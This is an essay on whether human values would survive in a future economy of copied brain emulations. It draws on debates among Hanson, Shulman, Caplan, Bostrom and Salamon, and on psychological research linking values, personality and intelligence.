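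The comparison also assumes that emulations can keep their jobs once other software is running on the same hardware. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argued that they might. In his August 2017 poll of his Twitter followers, only about a quarter expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software we already know. Most of the pessimism came from people who expected entirely new kinds to appear. Hanson saw no clear overall disadvantage in human-like software, but he expected its descendants to change a great deal.

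The Overcoming Bias post on brain code suggests that emulations would do best at broad, fairly stable tasks that depend on many others, such as managing an organisation, while ordinary software handled the details. If so, human values could still have a lot of influence even if emulations did only a small fraction of all work. A lawyer, for example, might stop checking clauses but still decide which contracts a firm should accept.

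All of this depends on emulations coming before general AI. Smigrodzki expected general AI long before anyone could upload a mouse, and AI progress since 2016 has made his prediction look better than Hanson's.

### Are values separate from the rest of a mind?

Hanson made a different argument about values in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 Overcoming Bias post. He was replying to Carl Shulman's prediction that emulations would form "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

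Hanson guessed that Shulman pictured a mind's values as fitting in a relatively small static file, though Shulman didn't use that phrase. If values were like this, it would be easy to give every worker the same ones. An employer could install the preferred file in the lawyer without changing how she drafts.

Hanson doubted that values in large minds could easily be separated from everything else. A lawyer's dislike of loopholes, for example, may be part of how she reads rather than an instruction she consults when she drafts a contract. It may affect which phrases make her uneasy and when she decides that a clause is finished. Removing the dislike could then change how she drafts.

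He also argued that changing people's loyalties could have hidden drawbacks. Genetic and cultural evolution have long favoured people who work well in loyal teams. If people could have become more loyal without losing something else, they probably would have done so already, so making emulations even more loyal might reduce another trait, such as mental agility. This warning is reasonable, but it applies best where the emulations' world resembles the one in which humans evolved. Humans were under little selection pressure to calmly let a copy end after an hour's work, so some changes of that sort may have very small drawbacks.

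Hanson's reply is also a problem for the view that values persist. He pointed out that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge, and that finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. So a million copies of the lawyer in different jobs might stop sharing her values even if nobody edits them. If values are closely tied to the rest of a mind, they are harder to replace deliberately, but they may also change whenever the mind learns something new.

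Not all of Shulman's proposals require separable values, either. Hanson quotes Shulman's suggestion that employers use psychological tests and staged situations to find copies with the right loyalties. An employer can do this without knowing where in the brain loyalty comes from, just as a dog breeder can choose a calm puppy without knowing neuroscience.

### Whose values would last

Whole-mind copying preserves the values of the people copied, which may not be typical or good. Hanson told Horgan that most emulations would descend from the few hundred people who were most productive in the emulation economy. According to the summary of his book, emulations would be about as elite as billionaires and Olympic gold medalists, and would reject many of the values people hold dear today.

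Suppose that one person in 200 is content to make a copy that works for an hour and is then deleted. If employers fill every job with copies of such people, every worker has a human attitude to death, but one that 99.5 percent of people before emulation would not have shared. Broad human desires, such as those for friends, status and love, may survive while convictions that most people consider essential almost disappear.

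Oesterheld suggests that scanning children may become profitable if they adapt more easily to the emulation economy. This might give an advantage to ruthless governments and to psychopathic parents, whose children are more likely to be psychopathic themselves. Copying a psychopathic child's whole mind would also copy the child's lack of concern for other people. Oesterheld also expects emulations to have less money for charity than today's elites, because competition would keep their wages low, and thinks they might care less about preserving nature.

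Hanson can answer that he was only asking whether the future would resemble us for longer with emulations than with ordinary software. An unusual person may still have far more in common with the rest of us than a program does. This is persuasive for things like friendship and humour, which a program might lack entirely, but less so for moral values. Hanson himself told Horgan that programmers can write desires into ordinary software explicitly. If they could do this well, a program with no human ancestry might treat people better than a million copies of a ruthless person would.

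## The view that competition picks the values it wants by choosing among people

An employer who can't remove the lawyer's dislike of weekend work can still replace her with someone who drafts almost as well and likes working on Saturdays. The employer doesn't need to understand either lawyer's brain to do this.

Large lineages give employers a strong reason to look for such people. In the earlier example, the lawyer's free Saturdays reduce her output by 5 percent, which an employer might tolerate in one worker. But if each of a million copies could otherwise produce $20,000 worth of contracts a year, the free Saturdays would cost $1 billion a year, while training a replacement would cost only $2 million. Even a habit that reduced output by a tenth of a percent would cost $20 million a year. The replacement could also be worse at drafting than the lawyer, as long as she was less than 5 percent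 worse.

### How falling wages favour unusual values

Hanson argued for this view in 1994, starting with why human values now evolve slowly. If people inherit a wish for large families, that wish should become more common. He cited the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. But raising a generation takes decades, and he thought the world was changing too fast for such selection to keep up. A copied emulation can start work immediately, so the speed of selection depends mainly on who will pay for copies and whether anyone forbids them.

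Suppose an emulated contract lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, and firms have scanned a thousand lawyers. Pay starts at $100,000, and most of the lawyers are willing to make copies. The copies compete for work, so pay falls. At $60,000, most of the lawyers decide that a copy's life would not be worth living and stop making copies. The others continue, and pay keeps falling. Only ten are still making copies at $20,000, and only one at $11,000.

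Hanson described two limits that could end this process. Pay might fall until almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making, or until any further cut in living standards would reduce workers' output by more than it saved. If the mix of values stayed as it is today, the process would end at the first limit, because few productive people would work for subsistence pay. But the mix changes as pay falls, because people who refuse low pay stop making copies while others continue. The most common values soon become those of a few capable people who value life even when it is hard.

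Investors who lend money for copies can speed up this selection. They want to be repaid, so Hanson expected them to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". He advised anyone hoping to be copied widely to ask whether they could enjoy a hard and alien life, learn new skills quickly and get along with people like themselves. Once investors have found the most suitable people, choosing among people can do little more to change values, and further change has to come from the drift and adjustment described earlier.

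Hanson counts wages per product, so the person who accepts the lowest daily wage does not always win. Suppose one lawyer works for $40 a day and drafts one contract, while another wants more comfort, insists on $60, and drafts two. The second lawyer costs only $30 per contract, so she wins. A value that leads someone to demand higher pay can therefore survive competition, but only if that person's advantage in skill is large enough to offset the extra pay.

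Hanson also expected the people keenest on copying themselves to lose out eventually. Their lineages would grow quickly at first, but they would spend money on copies that didn't earn it back, and lineages that invested more carefully would overtake them. The winners would give up "frills" that didn't contribute enough to long-term productivity, but keep any leisure that did.

He applied the same reasoning to people who don't much mind a copy's death and might see it as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em*, points out that this attitude needn't be common or even correct. Employers don't have to persuade anyone to adopt it, because people who already have it will volunteer for jobs that end in deletion.

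Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. It could leave many emulated workers wanting something they couldn't have, because early emulation technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Employers can avoid a value by choosing other people to copy only if some capable people lack it. Many adults today don't want children, so this desire may be easier to avoid than Hanson supposed. A more general wish to have someone to look after may be so widespread that copying different people wouldn't remove it.

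### Would employers choose docile people?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thought this reasoning led to much stranger workers than Hanson described. In a critical review on Econlib, he noted that *The Age of Em* predicts emulations' behavior from how people behave now, but also says employers will copy only a tiny hand-picked group. He asked why employers wouldn't pick "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who would serve without complaint.

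Caplan later expanded his argument. He expects that most people, and therefore the law, won't treat emulations as human. Humans will at first control whose brains they copy and the conditions the copies wake up in, so they will act out of self-interest and have the option of slavery. The only selfish reason he sees for treating workers better is that owners don't know how much each one can do. But an owner could test a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, then demand the same performance from the rest. If owners also choose docile people to copy, they have little reason to fear a rebellion. He concluded that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". In another post on Econlib (2016), he argued that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience.

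In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepted that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but he thought extreme cases were implausible. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs. We can still understand those men by comparing them with ourselves, and Hanson expected that we could understand emulations the same way.

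He also doubted that docility makes people productive. The Overcoming Bias post *My Caplan Turing Test* argues that employers would prioritize docility highly only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Docility seems poorly suited to work that requires creativity, initiative or persuading others. Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?* reports that at a public debate in New York, Hanson expected engineers to model emulations on the best workers, while Caplan expected them to scan only the most docile.

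For the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed research on slavery and found no data on what buyers paid for docility. He did find that buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave would not run away. That guarantee is fairly close to what Caplan had in mind, so this evidence doesn't clearly favour Hanson. The blogger Bradley Hansen also warned in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that Hanson's review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong.

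The same post reports that personality researchers group docility with being submissive, dependent and pliant. Such people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Hanson thought that, of these, only agreeableness suggested higher productivity in most jobs. If he is right, a firm that chose workers for docility alone would also tend to get more anxious ones, a correlated response. But this is only a tendency, so a firm that plans to copy one person a million times can afford to search for someone who is both docile and calm.

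In a further Econlib (2016) post, Caplan answered that research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and successfully under threat of death, though he acknowledged that this was only one example. The example also gives owners little reason to choose docile people, because fear made the scientists work hard whether they were docile or not.

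Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's argument, pointed out that emulations may run so fast that a worker whose human owner checks on her once a day would experience three or four years between checks. A worker who spends years unsupervised needs to notice problems and want to solve them, which obedience alone doesn't ensure. Caplan's prediction therefore seems most plausible for routine work that owners can measure easily, and least plausible for managers.

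Employers might want some of the traits that Caplan expected them to avoid. In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argued that breaks make workers more productive, that wandering minds find hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and friendship help people form useful working relationships. If he is right, the lawyer's dozen friends may be one reason she is worth copying.

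Much of Hanson's book depends on whether he or Caplan is right. Hanson challenged Caplan to check the claims on five random pages, and Caplan judged about 80 percent of them wrong. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among Caplan's 19 usable verdicts. Half of these disagreements came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots.

Employers may also have less choice than Caplan assumed. Hanson expected the first scans to destroy the original brain, so he argued in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Someone with good prospects is unlikely to volunteer for slavery. But this may not protect workers for long. Hanson also noted that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every slave's job.

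### Choosing among copies of the same person

Shulman thought the best people to scan would have some mixture of high productivity, suitable views about personal identity and suitable values. Views about identity matter because a firm could save an emulation when it is fresh and alert, run a copy for an hour, delete that copy and start another. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks, provided the copies accepted deletion.

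People might accept deletion for different reasons. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. A soldier might think that she dies and still agree to die for her country, provided that other copies carried on her projects. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree if her replacement would do more good. An employer who needs workers to accept deletion has no obvious reason to prefer the soldier's patriotism to a philosopher's belief that she would survive. The employer will copy whichever of them is best at drafting, and her reason for accepting deletion will spread with her.

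The loyalty tests that Shulman proposed should work better on copies than on ordinary job applicants. Human applicants remember previous tests and can warn each other, but every fresh copy of the lawyer takes each test for the first time. Shulman also suggested observing the emulation's software directly. That would help only if firms knew what loyalty looks like in a brain, and they may not if they can copy minds only as wholes.

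Firms can also look for training that changes a value. Shulman imagined educating thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them and using the best as templates for the next generation. He thought the same methods could produce workers with trusted motivations. A firm could try this on the lawyer's dislike of Saturday work, giving one copy more enjoyable Saturday colleagues and another a year of long holidays in return. If only one course of training in 1,000 changes her attitude without harming her drafting, an ordinary employer would give up, but a firm that tried 5,000 courses would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. This assumes that the results are independent, but copies of one woman may all resist for the same reason, in which case 5,000 attempts might achieve little more than a single attempt.

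Hanson had described something similar in 1994, including that someone might use drugs or torture, restarting from the same saved mind after each failure. He didn't recommend this, and he suspected that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough to make it unnecessary. As evidence, he claimed that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins reared apart, but he gave no source.

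Training may also change values that the firm isn't testing. Perhaps the successful copy likes working on Saturdays because she has lost interest in her friends. If the firm tests only her drafting and her attitude to weekends, it won't notice, and every copy of the new template will care less about those friends.

A firm that only wants to keep the lawyer loyal might use Shulman's remedy for drifting values and replace her copies with fresh ones made from the saved state. But the saved state is a whole brain, so returning to it also restores her faith, her sense of humour and her opinion of her sister. If the firm replaces every copy after each round, all of them will start the next round religious, even after thousands of rounds, which prevents the gradual loss of faith described earlier from accumulating.

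Replacing copies also erases everything they have learned. In his Overcoming Bias reply to Shulman, Hanson objected that a firm relying on brief copies of one central mind might innovate much less, because it may have no easy way to combine what different copies learn in different jobs. The firm can save a newer version of the lawyer after she has learned a new branch of law, but that version will also include any other changes in her since the last one. So how long her values stay frozen depends on how often her job requires new knowledge. A contract lawyer may need updating every year. Shulman's examples include police and officials who enforce a fixed constitution, and they might need it far less often.

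### Contracts instead of shared values

In the same reply, Hanson argued that employers wouldn't need to choose workers' values so carefully. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman expected from loyal groups. Before copying, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Employers would still favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but this would take "probably much less" selection than producing workers devoted to a group.

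Hanson compared these workers to farmers, who for centuries faced starvation if their land produced too little. The farmers didn't have to share values for this system to work. He added that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. A million lawyers who all want the firm to succeed still need a way to decide who drafts which contract.

A copy may change her mind an hour before the agreed end. The firm then needs a court, or control over the hardware, to enforce the agreement, so contracts reduce the need for selection only where enforcement is reliable and cheap. Where it is, an employer has little reason to care whether the lawyer is more devoted to her firm, her God or her friends, as long as she keeps to the terms. Employers would then select for fewer of her values, and the rest would spread with her skill.

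### Values that nobody pays to remove

Choosing a different lawyer who will work Saturdays solves the firm's problem, but it also replaces all the first lawyer's other values. Suppose the new lawyer is an atheist who loves opera and distrusts governments. Her lineage spreads these values as reliably as the old one spread religion, although the firm chose her only for her drafting and her willingness to work weekends. The first lawyer's faith disappears from contract law because that lawyer also disliked weekend work, which cost the firm money.

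Being able to choose among people makes it much less likely that any particular person's values will last, but it doesn't separate values from skills. An employer will pay to avoid a value only up to the amount that value costs the firm, so a value that costs nothing gives the employer no reason to switch to someone else. Even a costly value may survive if the firm can't find anyone else with nearly the same skill, which depends on how closely values correlate with ability across people.

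The firm's choice may be especially narrow if a few people get a head start. Hanson thought that if scanning were very expensive compared with copying, or if hardware were cheap enough to run the earliest emulations very fast, latecomers might be unable to match the experience and proven record of those emulations. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. There might be only one or two good contract lawyers among them, and an employer might have to accept one who wants Saturdays off.

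Whoever chose those first few dozen people would therefore have a lot of influence over later values. Shulman hoped that careful selection, testing and cultivation could give early emulations benevolent characters. If a government chose people who were kind as well as able, their kindness could spread through the economy without any employer paying for it. But if kindness reduced output, employers would have a reason to look for equally able people who were less kind.

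## The view that minds will be taken apart or altered

On the third view, engineers will eventually learn to alter emulated minds, run parts of them separately, or both. An employer could then remove the lawyer's dislike of Saturday work, or run her drafting skill without the rest of her, instead of looking for someone else. The need to copy values along with skills would be a temporary technical limit.

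In 1994 Hanson himself expected the emulation era to end once people could merge minds or split off parts of them, which he called "partials", or once ordinary AI became cheap enough to compete. Many of his conclusions might then no longer apply, and he found the next era particularly hard to predict. He and the people who hold the third view therefore disagree more about how much happens before linkage ends than about whether it ends.

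*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, the opening post of an online discussion, proposes, as a hypothesis for readers to test, that minds close to being emulations would quickly choose to become something else.

### A market in parts of minds

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 report on emulation, had already imagined what might follow Hanson's era. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described a scenario he called "The Mindless Outsourcers", which begins as Hanson's does, with people who become emulations and make many copies of themselves.

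Neuroscience and AI then improve until engineers can isolate single abilities, which Bostrom calls modules, and connect them to modules from other people's minds. Modules from different minds may not work together at first, so engineers may have to train them. A module that follows a common standard can work with more of the other modules and earns more, so its owner has a reason to adopt the standard. If several standards survive, some modules can specialise in translating between them.

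Bostrom imagines a whole emulation who can buy mental skills as modules. She asks why she should know arithmetic when she can rent it from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. whenever she does her accounts. She might also hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and even an executive module to scan her goals and manage her affairs accordingly. Each module makes her more efficient and leaves her doing less of her own thinking.

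Some emulations would prefer to use their own abilities rather than outsource them. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They would cost more per unit of work, so competitors who outsourced would gradually displace them. This would happen even if only a few people liked outsourcing. Bostrom assumed that at least a few people alive today would happily outsource and copy themselves as often as they could, and their share would grow whatever everyone else did.

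In this market, a firm could rent the lawyer's drafting module without running the parts of her mind that hold her faith, her attachment to her friends and her wish to keep Saturdays free. It could also connect that module to the motivation of someone who enjoys weekend work. A trade in modules would thus allow skills to be selected separately from values, much as recombination allows genes to be selected separately from one another.

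Bostrom worried that consciousness, as well as particular values, could be lost. He thought a mind on a silicon chip could matter as much as one in a skull, but a network of modules might not be conscious, just as we usually assume that a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its staff. If so, an economy of such networks could be very rich but have nobody in it to benefit.

He distinguished two ways people like us could lose. We might run out of resources and die out, or we might keep our numbers while our share of the population and its wealth shrinks. In the second case, the lawyer's values could last indefinitely among a few hobbyists but have almost no influence on the economy.

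### Why the parts might have to stay together

Bostrom also suggested that none of this might happen, because the most efficient unit could turn out to be a group of abilities about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might have to fit the language module it works with, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Abilities that developed in one mind would already fit each other. If modules depend on each other this closely, a common standard may be almost unworkable, and a firm that wants one ability would have to take the others too.

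For the lawyer, the difficulty might be that her drafting skill begins as a feeling that a phrase is wrong. She then needs her command of language to find a better phrase, and her judgement to decide whether the clause deserves another hour. With someone else's judgement, she might take the same feeling as a reason to give up.

Whether outsourcing is worthwhile then depends on how much work it takes to connect the parts. Suppose a rented module drafts 20 percent faster than the lawyer, but a quarter of the working time is spent giving it information about the client. Output is 1.2 × 0.75, or 90 percent of hers, so she keeps her job. If better standards cut that time to a tenth, output rises to 108 percent and she loses it. Economists have long studied the similar question of when firms should buy a service rather than do the work themselves. Bostrom cited that research, including Ronald Coase's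 1937 paper on the nature of the firm, but didn't try to apply it.

He saw no compelling reason to think that modules must stay together, because human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurons. Engineers working with emulations could copy modules at will, send far more information between brains and build structures that living tissue can't support. But he gave no probability that outsourcing would win, and he said there was no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads to such outcomes by default. He said he wanted to undermine confidence in a good outcome, which is weaker than predicting a bad one.

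Bostrom's counter-case is brief but important to the argument about values. The linkage Hanson described weakens as neuroscience improves. But if abilities work well only with the parts of the mind they developed alongside, linkage could survive a complete understanding of the brain, because a firm that knew how to separate the lawyer's skills from the rest of the mind would lose money by doing so.

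It would still protect human values only partly. Bostrom pointed out that the winners might be as complex as human minds but have a radically different architecture. In a second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers stay conscious. Competition favours those who do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some economic measure, so even a mind that stays whole can lose its interest in music.

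Some apparently useless values might survive as signals. If the lawyer gives a tenth of her income to her church, clients may infer that she keeps her promises. Bostrom thought we shouldn't count on this. Many extravagant displays in nature come from competition for mates, whereas emulations reproduce by copying. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly and certify that it had the desired quality. Engineers who understood brains well enough to isolate honesty could presumably check for it too, and the donations would then be an expense that was no longer needed as evidence.

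### Changing a brain without understanding it

The market in modules depends on a great deal of knowledge about brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon described a way to change brains with much less knowledge. She presented this joint work with Shulman at a conference on artificial general intelligence on 4 August, according to AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011). She summarized Bostrom's essay as an account of a world where people can engineer job skills separately from the components that now accompany them, but added no argument for his scenario.

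Like Hanson, Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", but added that "if evolution can try variations, so can we". Evolution produced the human brain without understanding anything. People with emulations could try biological changes and different kinds of education, then copy any version that worked onto all their computers at once.

A firm that wanted to make an emulated lawyer more intelligent could work much as a breeder does. It would make 1,000 copies of her, alter each copy's brain model at random and give them all the same tests. Most alterations would do harm, and some copies might be confused or in distress. The firm would keep the few that did best and repeat the process with them. It could do this without a theory of intelligence, though it would need a good test and a saved state to return to.

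Nobody knows what else a successful edit has changed. As with experimental training, the firm's tests could miss a loss of concern for her friends. The next round of edits would start from the altered mind, so unnoticed changes would build up along with the gains in her score.

Checking a few values wouldn't help much. Suppose she has 20 values, and each edit that raises her score has a 90 percent chance of leaving any particular value alone, independently of the others. The chance that an edit leaves all 20 alone is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If the firm tests two of the values and rejects every edit that disturbs either, an accepted edit still has only about a 15 percent chance of leaving all 20 alone. These numbers are invented, and real values are unlikely to be independent, but the problem gets worse with each further edit. Salamon warned that once people start editing,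 brains can become inhuman fast.

Choosing a good template would give the process a better starting point. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, thought it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. But the first people to volunteer may be unusually willing to take risks, especially if scanning destroys the brain and often fails. Those who then agree to experiments on their own copies must also tolerate making many damaged copies. Both conditions tend to exclude cautious people, who would be most likely to stop when a copy's values began to change.

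### Going slowly and stopping early

One remedy is to leave a long time between rounds of editing. The improved copies could use that time to study the process that produced them and find ways to make the next round disturb values less. Eventually they might understand brains well enough to make further improvements with little or no change in values, ideally before their own values have moved very far.

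A long interval also makes testing more reliable. A firm can measure drafting speed in an afternoon, but it may need months of a copy's experience to tell whether her judgement has improved. Running her faster would fit those months into less calendar time, but unaltered emulations running at the same speed would have just as much subjective time to watch her.

A weakness of this remedy is that the improved copies judge the changes by the values they have now. A lawyer who lost her concern for her friends in the third round has no reason to restore it in the fourth. Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" for a similar problem. Before changing herself, an emulation would give agents she trusts the power to reverse the change if they think she wouldn't have approved of it beforehand. An unaltered copy of herself could do this because she has the right values, but after enough rounds she may no longer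 be able to follow what her more intelligent successor is doing.

The other remedy is to stop after a few rounds, when the minds are somewhat more intelligent than any human and their values are not too different from ours. These minds could then work on something safer than further blind editing, such as designing an AI whose goals people can trust. Stopping early limits the damage but gives up most of the gain, and nobody can say in advance which round is the last safe one.

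Both remedies take time, and a rival who skips them gets more intelligent workers sooner, so they require agreement among everyone able to edit emulations, strict regulation, or a single owner of the technology. Salamon thought a leading project might have more time than it seems. If it is four years ahead and its emulations run 1,000 times faster than people, they have 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety. She thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances overall, but was unsure whether anyone could make it arrive before other kinds of advanced AI.

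Bostrom considered taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of minds we value. This would be less wasteful than banning outsourcing, because firms could still outsource the tasks where it helped most. But a country that did this alone would fall behind less scrupulous ones. He concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy. He acknowledged that a singleton could also become permanently oppressive.

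### Which values each kind of change would remove

A clean edit changes only the trait that the engineer wants to change. Clean and blind edits would both break whole-mind linkage, but they would affect the lawyer's values differently. Her dislike of weekend work lowers her output. Assume that her faith does not affect it and that her love of exact wording raises it.

A firm that could edit one trait without disturbing others would remove her dislike of weekend work if the edit cost less than the Saturday work it was losing. It would keep her love of exact wording and have no reason to pay to change her faith. Its competitors would make the same calculation, so lineages with very different histories would lose the same few values that cost firms money and otherwise stay as varied as before.

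Blind edits could change any of the three. If the lawyer stopped caring about exact wording, the firm would probably notice because her contracts would get worse, and it would reject the edit unless it gained more elsewhere. It wouldn't notice a change in her faith. A value that doesn't affect her work, which is the safest kind under clean editing, is therefore among the most exposed under blind editing.

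The method of clean separation also matters. An engineer who starts with a whole mind and removes what lowers output will leave the lawyer's faith in place. But an engineer who assembles a worker from modules has to decide what to include, and every module needs computing power. If the lawyer's faith is a separate module that earns nothing, nobody will pay to run it. In Bostrom's full scenario, values with no effect on output would also disappear, because running them costs money.

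Blind edits would make the values of different lineages diverge. Suppose each accepted edit shifts the strength of a value up or down at random by a tenth of a standard deviation. Many of these shifts cancel, so after 100 edits a typical lineage has moved by about one standard deviation, which is 0.1 times the square root of 100. Some lineages become more religious and others less, so the change in the average depends, as before, on how many lineages share the work.

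Comparing unrelated lineages could therefore give some idea of which process was at work. A widespread loss of costly values, with little change in the rest, would suggest clean edits, although choosing different people to copy could produce a similar pattern. Changes in many values, in no common direction, would suggest blind edits. However, blind selection for intelligence would also change any value that shares a cause with intelligence, and would tend to push that value in the same direction in every lineage.

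The two processes could also follow one another. A few hundred rounds of blind editing might produce minds that understand brains well enough to make clean edits. If they still wanted to, those minds could use the original templates to restore the values that earlier rounds had disturbed.

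## How closely values go with productive ability in people

The number of people who draft as well as the lawyer but have different values depends on how strongly values correlate with ability. Psychologists have measured this correlation for many traits, but mostly in students, job applicants and conscripts, who are not much like the few people employers would copy.

### The traits that Hanson expects

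Hanson's book lists traits he expects selection for productivity to favour. In Oesterheld's summary, productive people today tend to be married, intelligent, extroverted, conscientious and not neurotic. Smarter people tend to be cooperative, patient, rational and law-abiding, and to favour trade with foreigners.

The same summary includes changes in values that don't depend on whom employers choose. Hanson expects most emulations to be at their most productive age, around 40 to 50 or older, and 50-year-olds support war less than younger people do. He also thinks poverty would move emulations towards "farmer" values, such as self-sacrifice, patriotism and acceptance of authority, and away from tolerance and love of novelty. Age and poverty would affect the lawyer's copies and her rival's copies alike, so these changes aren't evidence of how closely values go with ability.

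A correlation measures how closely two traits go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The covariance of 0.2 assumed earlier for drafting skill and piety is also their correlation, because each trait has a variance of 1. About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

Most of the traits on Hanson's list are only weakly related to intelligence. Stanek and Ones (2023) pooled a century of research in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, covering over 1,300 studies and more than 2 million people, according to the University of Minnesota. After correcting for unreliable tests, they found that general mental ability had a correlation of −0.02 with extraversion, 0.01 with conscientiousness and −0.08 with neuroticism, each based on more than 300,000 people. Of the five broad personality traits, only openness to experience had a sizeable correlation, at 0.26. One part of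 openness, an interest in ideas, had a correlation of 0.40.

Some narrower traits had higher correlations, including 0.32 for industriousness and 0.26 for compassion. If these hold, an employer who copies clever people will tend to get hard-working and kind ones as well. But the compassion figure probably comes mostly from Project Talent, a very large study that tested American high-school students in 1960. Compassion's correlation with fluid ability, the skill of solving unfamiliar problems, was −0.07. Stanek and Ones left Project Talent out of the analysis in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023). Most of their results changed little, and those that changed tended to become weaker.

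Even the sign of a small correlation can depend on which studies are combined. Stanek and Ones found a corrected correlation of 0.10 between intelligence and sociability, but *Personality and intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) found a negative one.

Hanson's claim, however, is about productivity, which depends only partly on intelligence. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that tests of general mental ability correlate about 0.31 with job performance, and conscientiousness about 0.19. Conscientiousness therefore belongs on Hanson's list even though it is almost unrelated to intelligence. Tolerance, by contrast, correlates 0.22 with intelligence, according to Stanek and Ones, but if it affects work only through intelligence, its correlation with job performance is only about 0.22 × 0.31, or 0.07.

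### Values measured directly

Personality traits describe what people usually do, whereas values are what they think is important, so someone can value creativity without being creative. *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi) pooled 60 studies that compared the five broad traits with ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model. Only two of the 50 corrected correlations were above 0.5. Agreeable people tended to value benevolence, the welfare of those close to them (0.61), and open people tended to value self-direction, or independent thought and action (0.52). Even the stronger correlation leaves more than 60 percent of the variation in how much people value benevolence unexplained.

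Emotional stability had no clear link with any of the ten values, so an employer who chooses the calm, stable workers on Hanson's list learns almost nothing about what they care about.

Few studies compare values with ability directly. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, tested 15,552 Australian adults as part of a job application. More intelligent applicants put more weight on self-direction, benevolence and universalism (tolerance and concern for people in general), and less on security, tradition and conformity. Values correlated with intelligence more strongly than personality traits did. But job applicants have a reason to describe themselves as an employer would like, and more intelligent applicants may be better at guessing what that is.

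These results complicate Hanson's picture of farmer-like emulations. Poverty might push workers towards tradition, but selection for intelligence would favour people who care less about it. Selection for conscientiousness would have the opposite effect, because Parks-Leduc and colleagues found that conscientious people value security (0.37) and conformity (0.27) more. Firms that need clever lawyers may therefore spread opposite values to those that need careful bookkeepers, even though both select only for productivity.

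The evidence on moral judgement is mixed. Employers might want someone like Shulman's consequentialist, who would accept deletion if her replacement could do more good. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies that found no relation between intelligence and a preference for consequentialist answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. On these results, selecting the best drafters should neither help nor hurt an employer looking for consequentialists.

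Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, report two studies with 1,320 people in total. Participants with higher cognitive ability had weaker moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral intuition such as concern for loyalty or purity. All participants described their own morals in questionnaires. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations* notes that people who reject strong moral intuitions may also be drawn to pursuits that reward abstract thinking.

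Weak moral intuitions don't necessarily lead to selfish behaviour. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) studied behaviour rather than stated views. They matched the military entrance tests of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, with official records from decades later. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 41 percent more likely to have given to charity, 30 percent more likely to have voted in a European election and 14 percent more likely to have an eco-friendly car.

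Results from laboratory games are less consistent. Of the nine experiments on intelligence and generosity that Elinder and Erixson cite, four found that more intelligent people gave less, three found that they gave more and two found no difference. The Swedish records are better evidence about ordinary life, but none of the three behaviours is purely unselfish, and someone who never gives to a registered charity may still regularly help her neighbours.

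### Shared causes and shared backgrounds

Clever people might give more because intelligence makes them generous, or because they grew up in families that encouraged both study and giving. Comparing brothers can partly separate these explanations. Among 5,890 pairs of twins, Elinder and Erixson found that one standard deviation of ability went with a 26 percent higher chance of giving, an 11 percent higher chance of voting and a 13 percent higher chance of having an eco-friendly car. Comparing twins within pairs reduced the link with voting by almost two thirds, so much of that link seems to come from things twins share.

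*Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) describes the published version, which used 5,786 twin pairs. In that version, the difference in car ownership between twins was not statistically significant. Income did not explain the remaining links, though education explained some of them.

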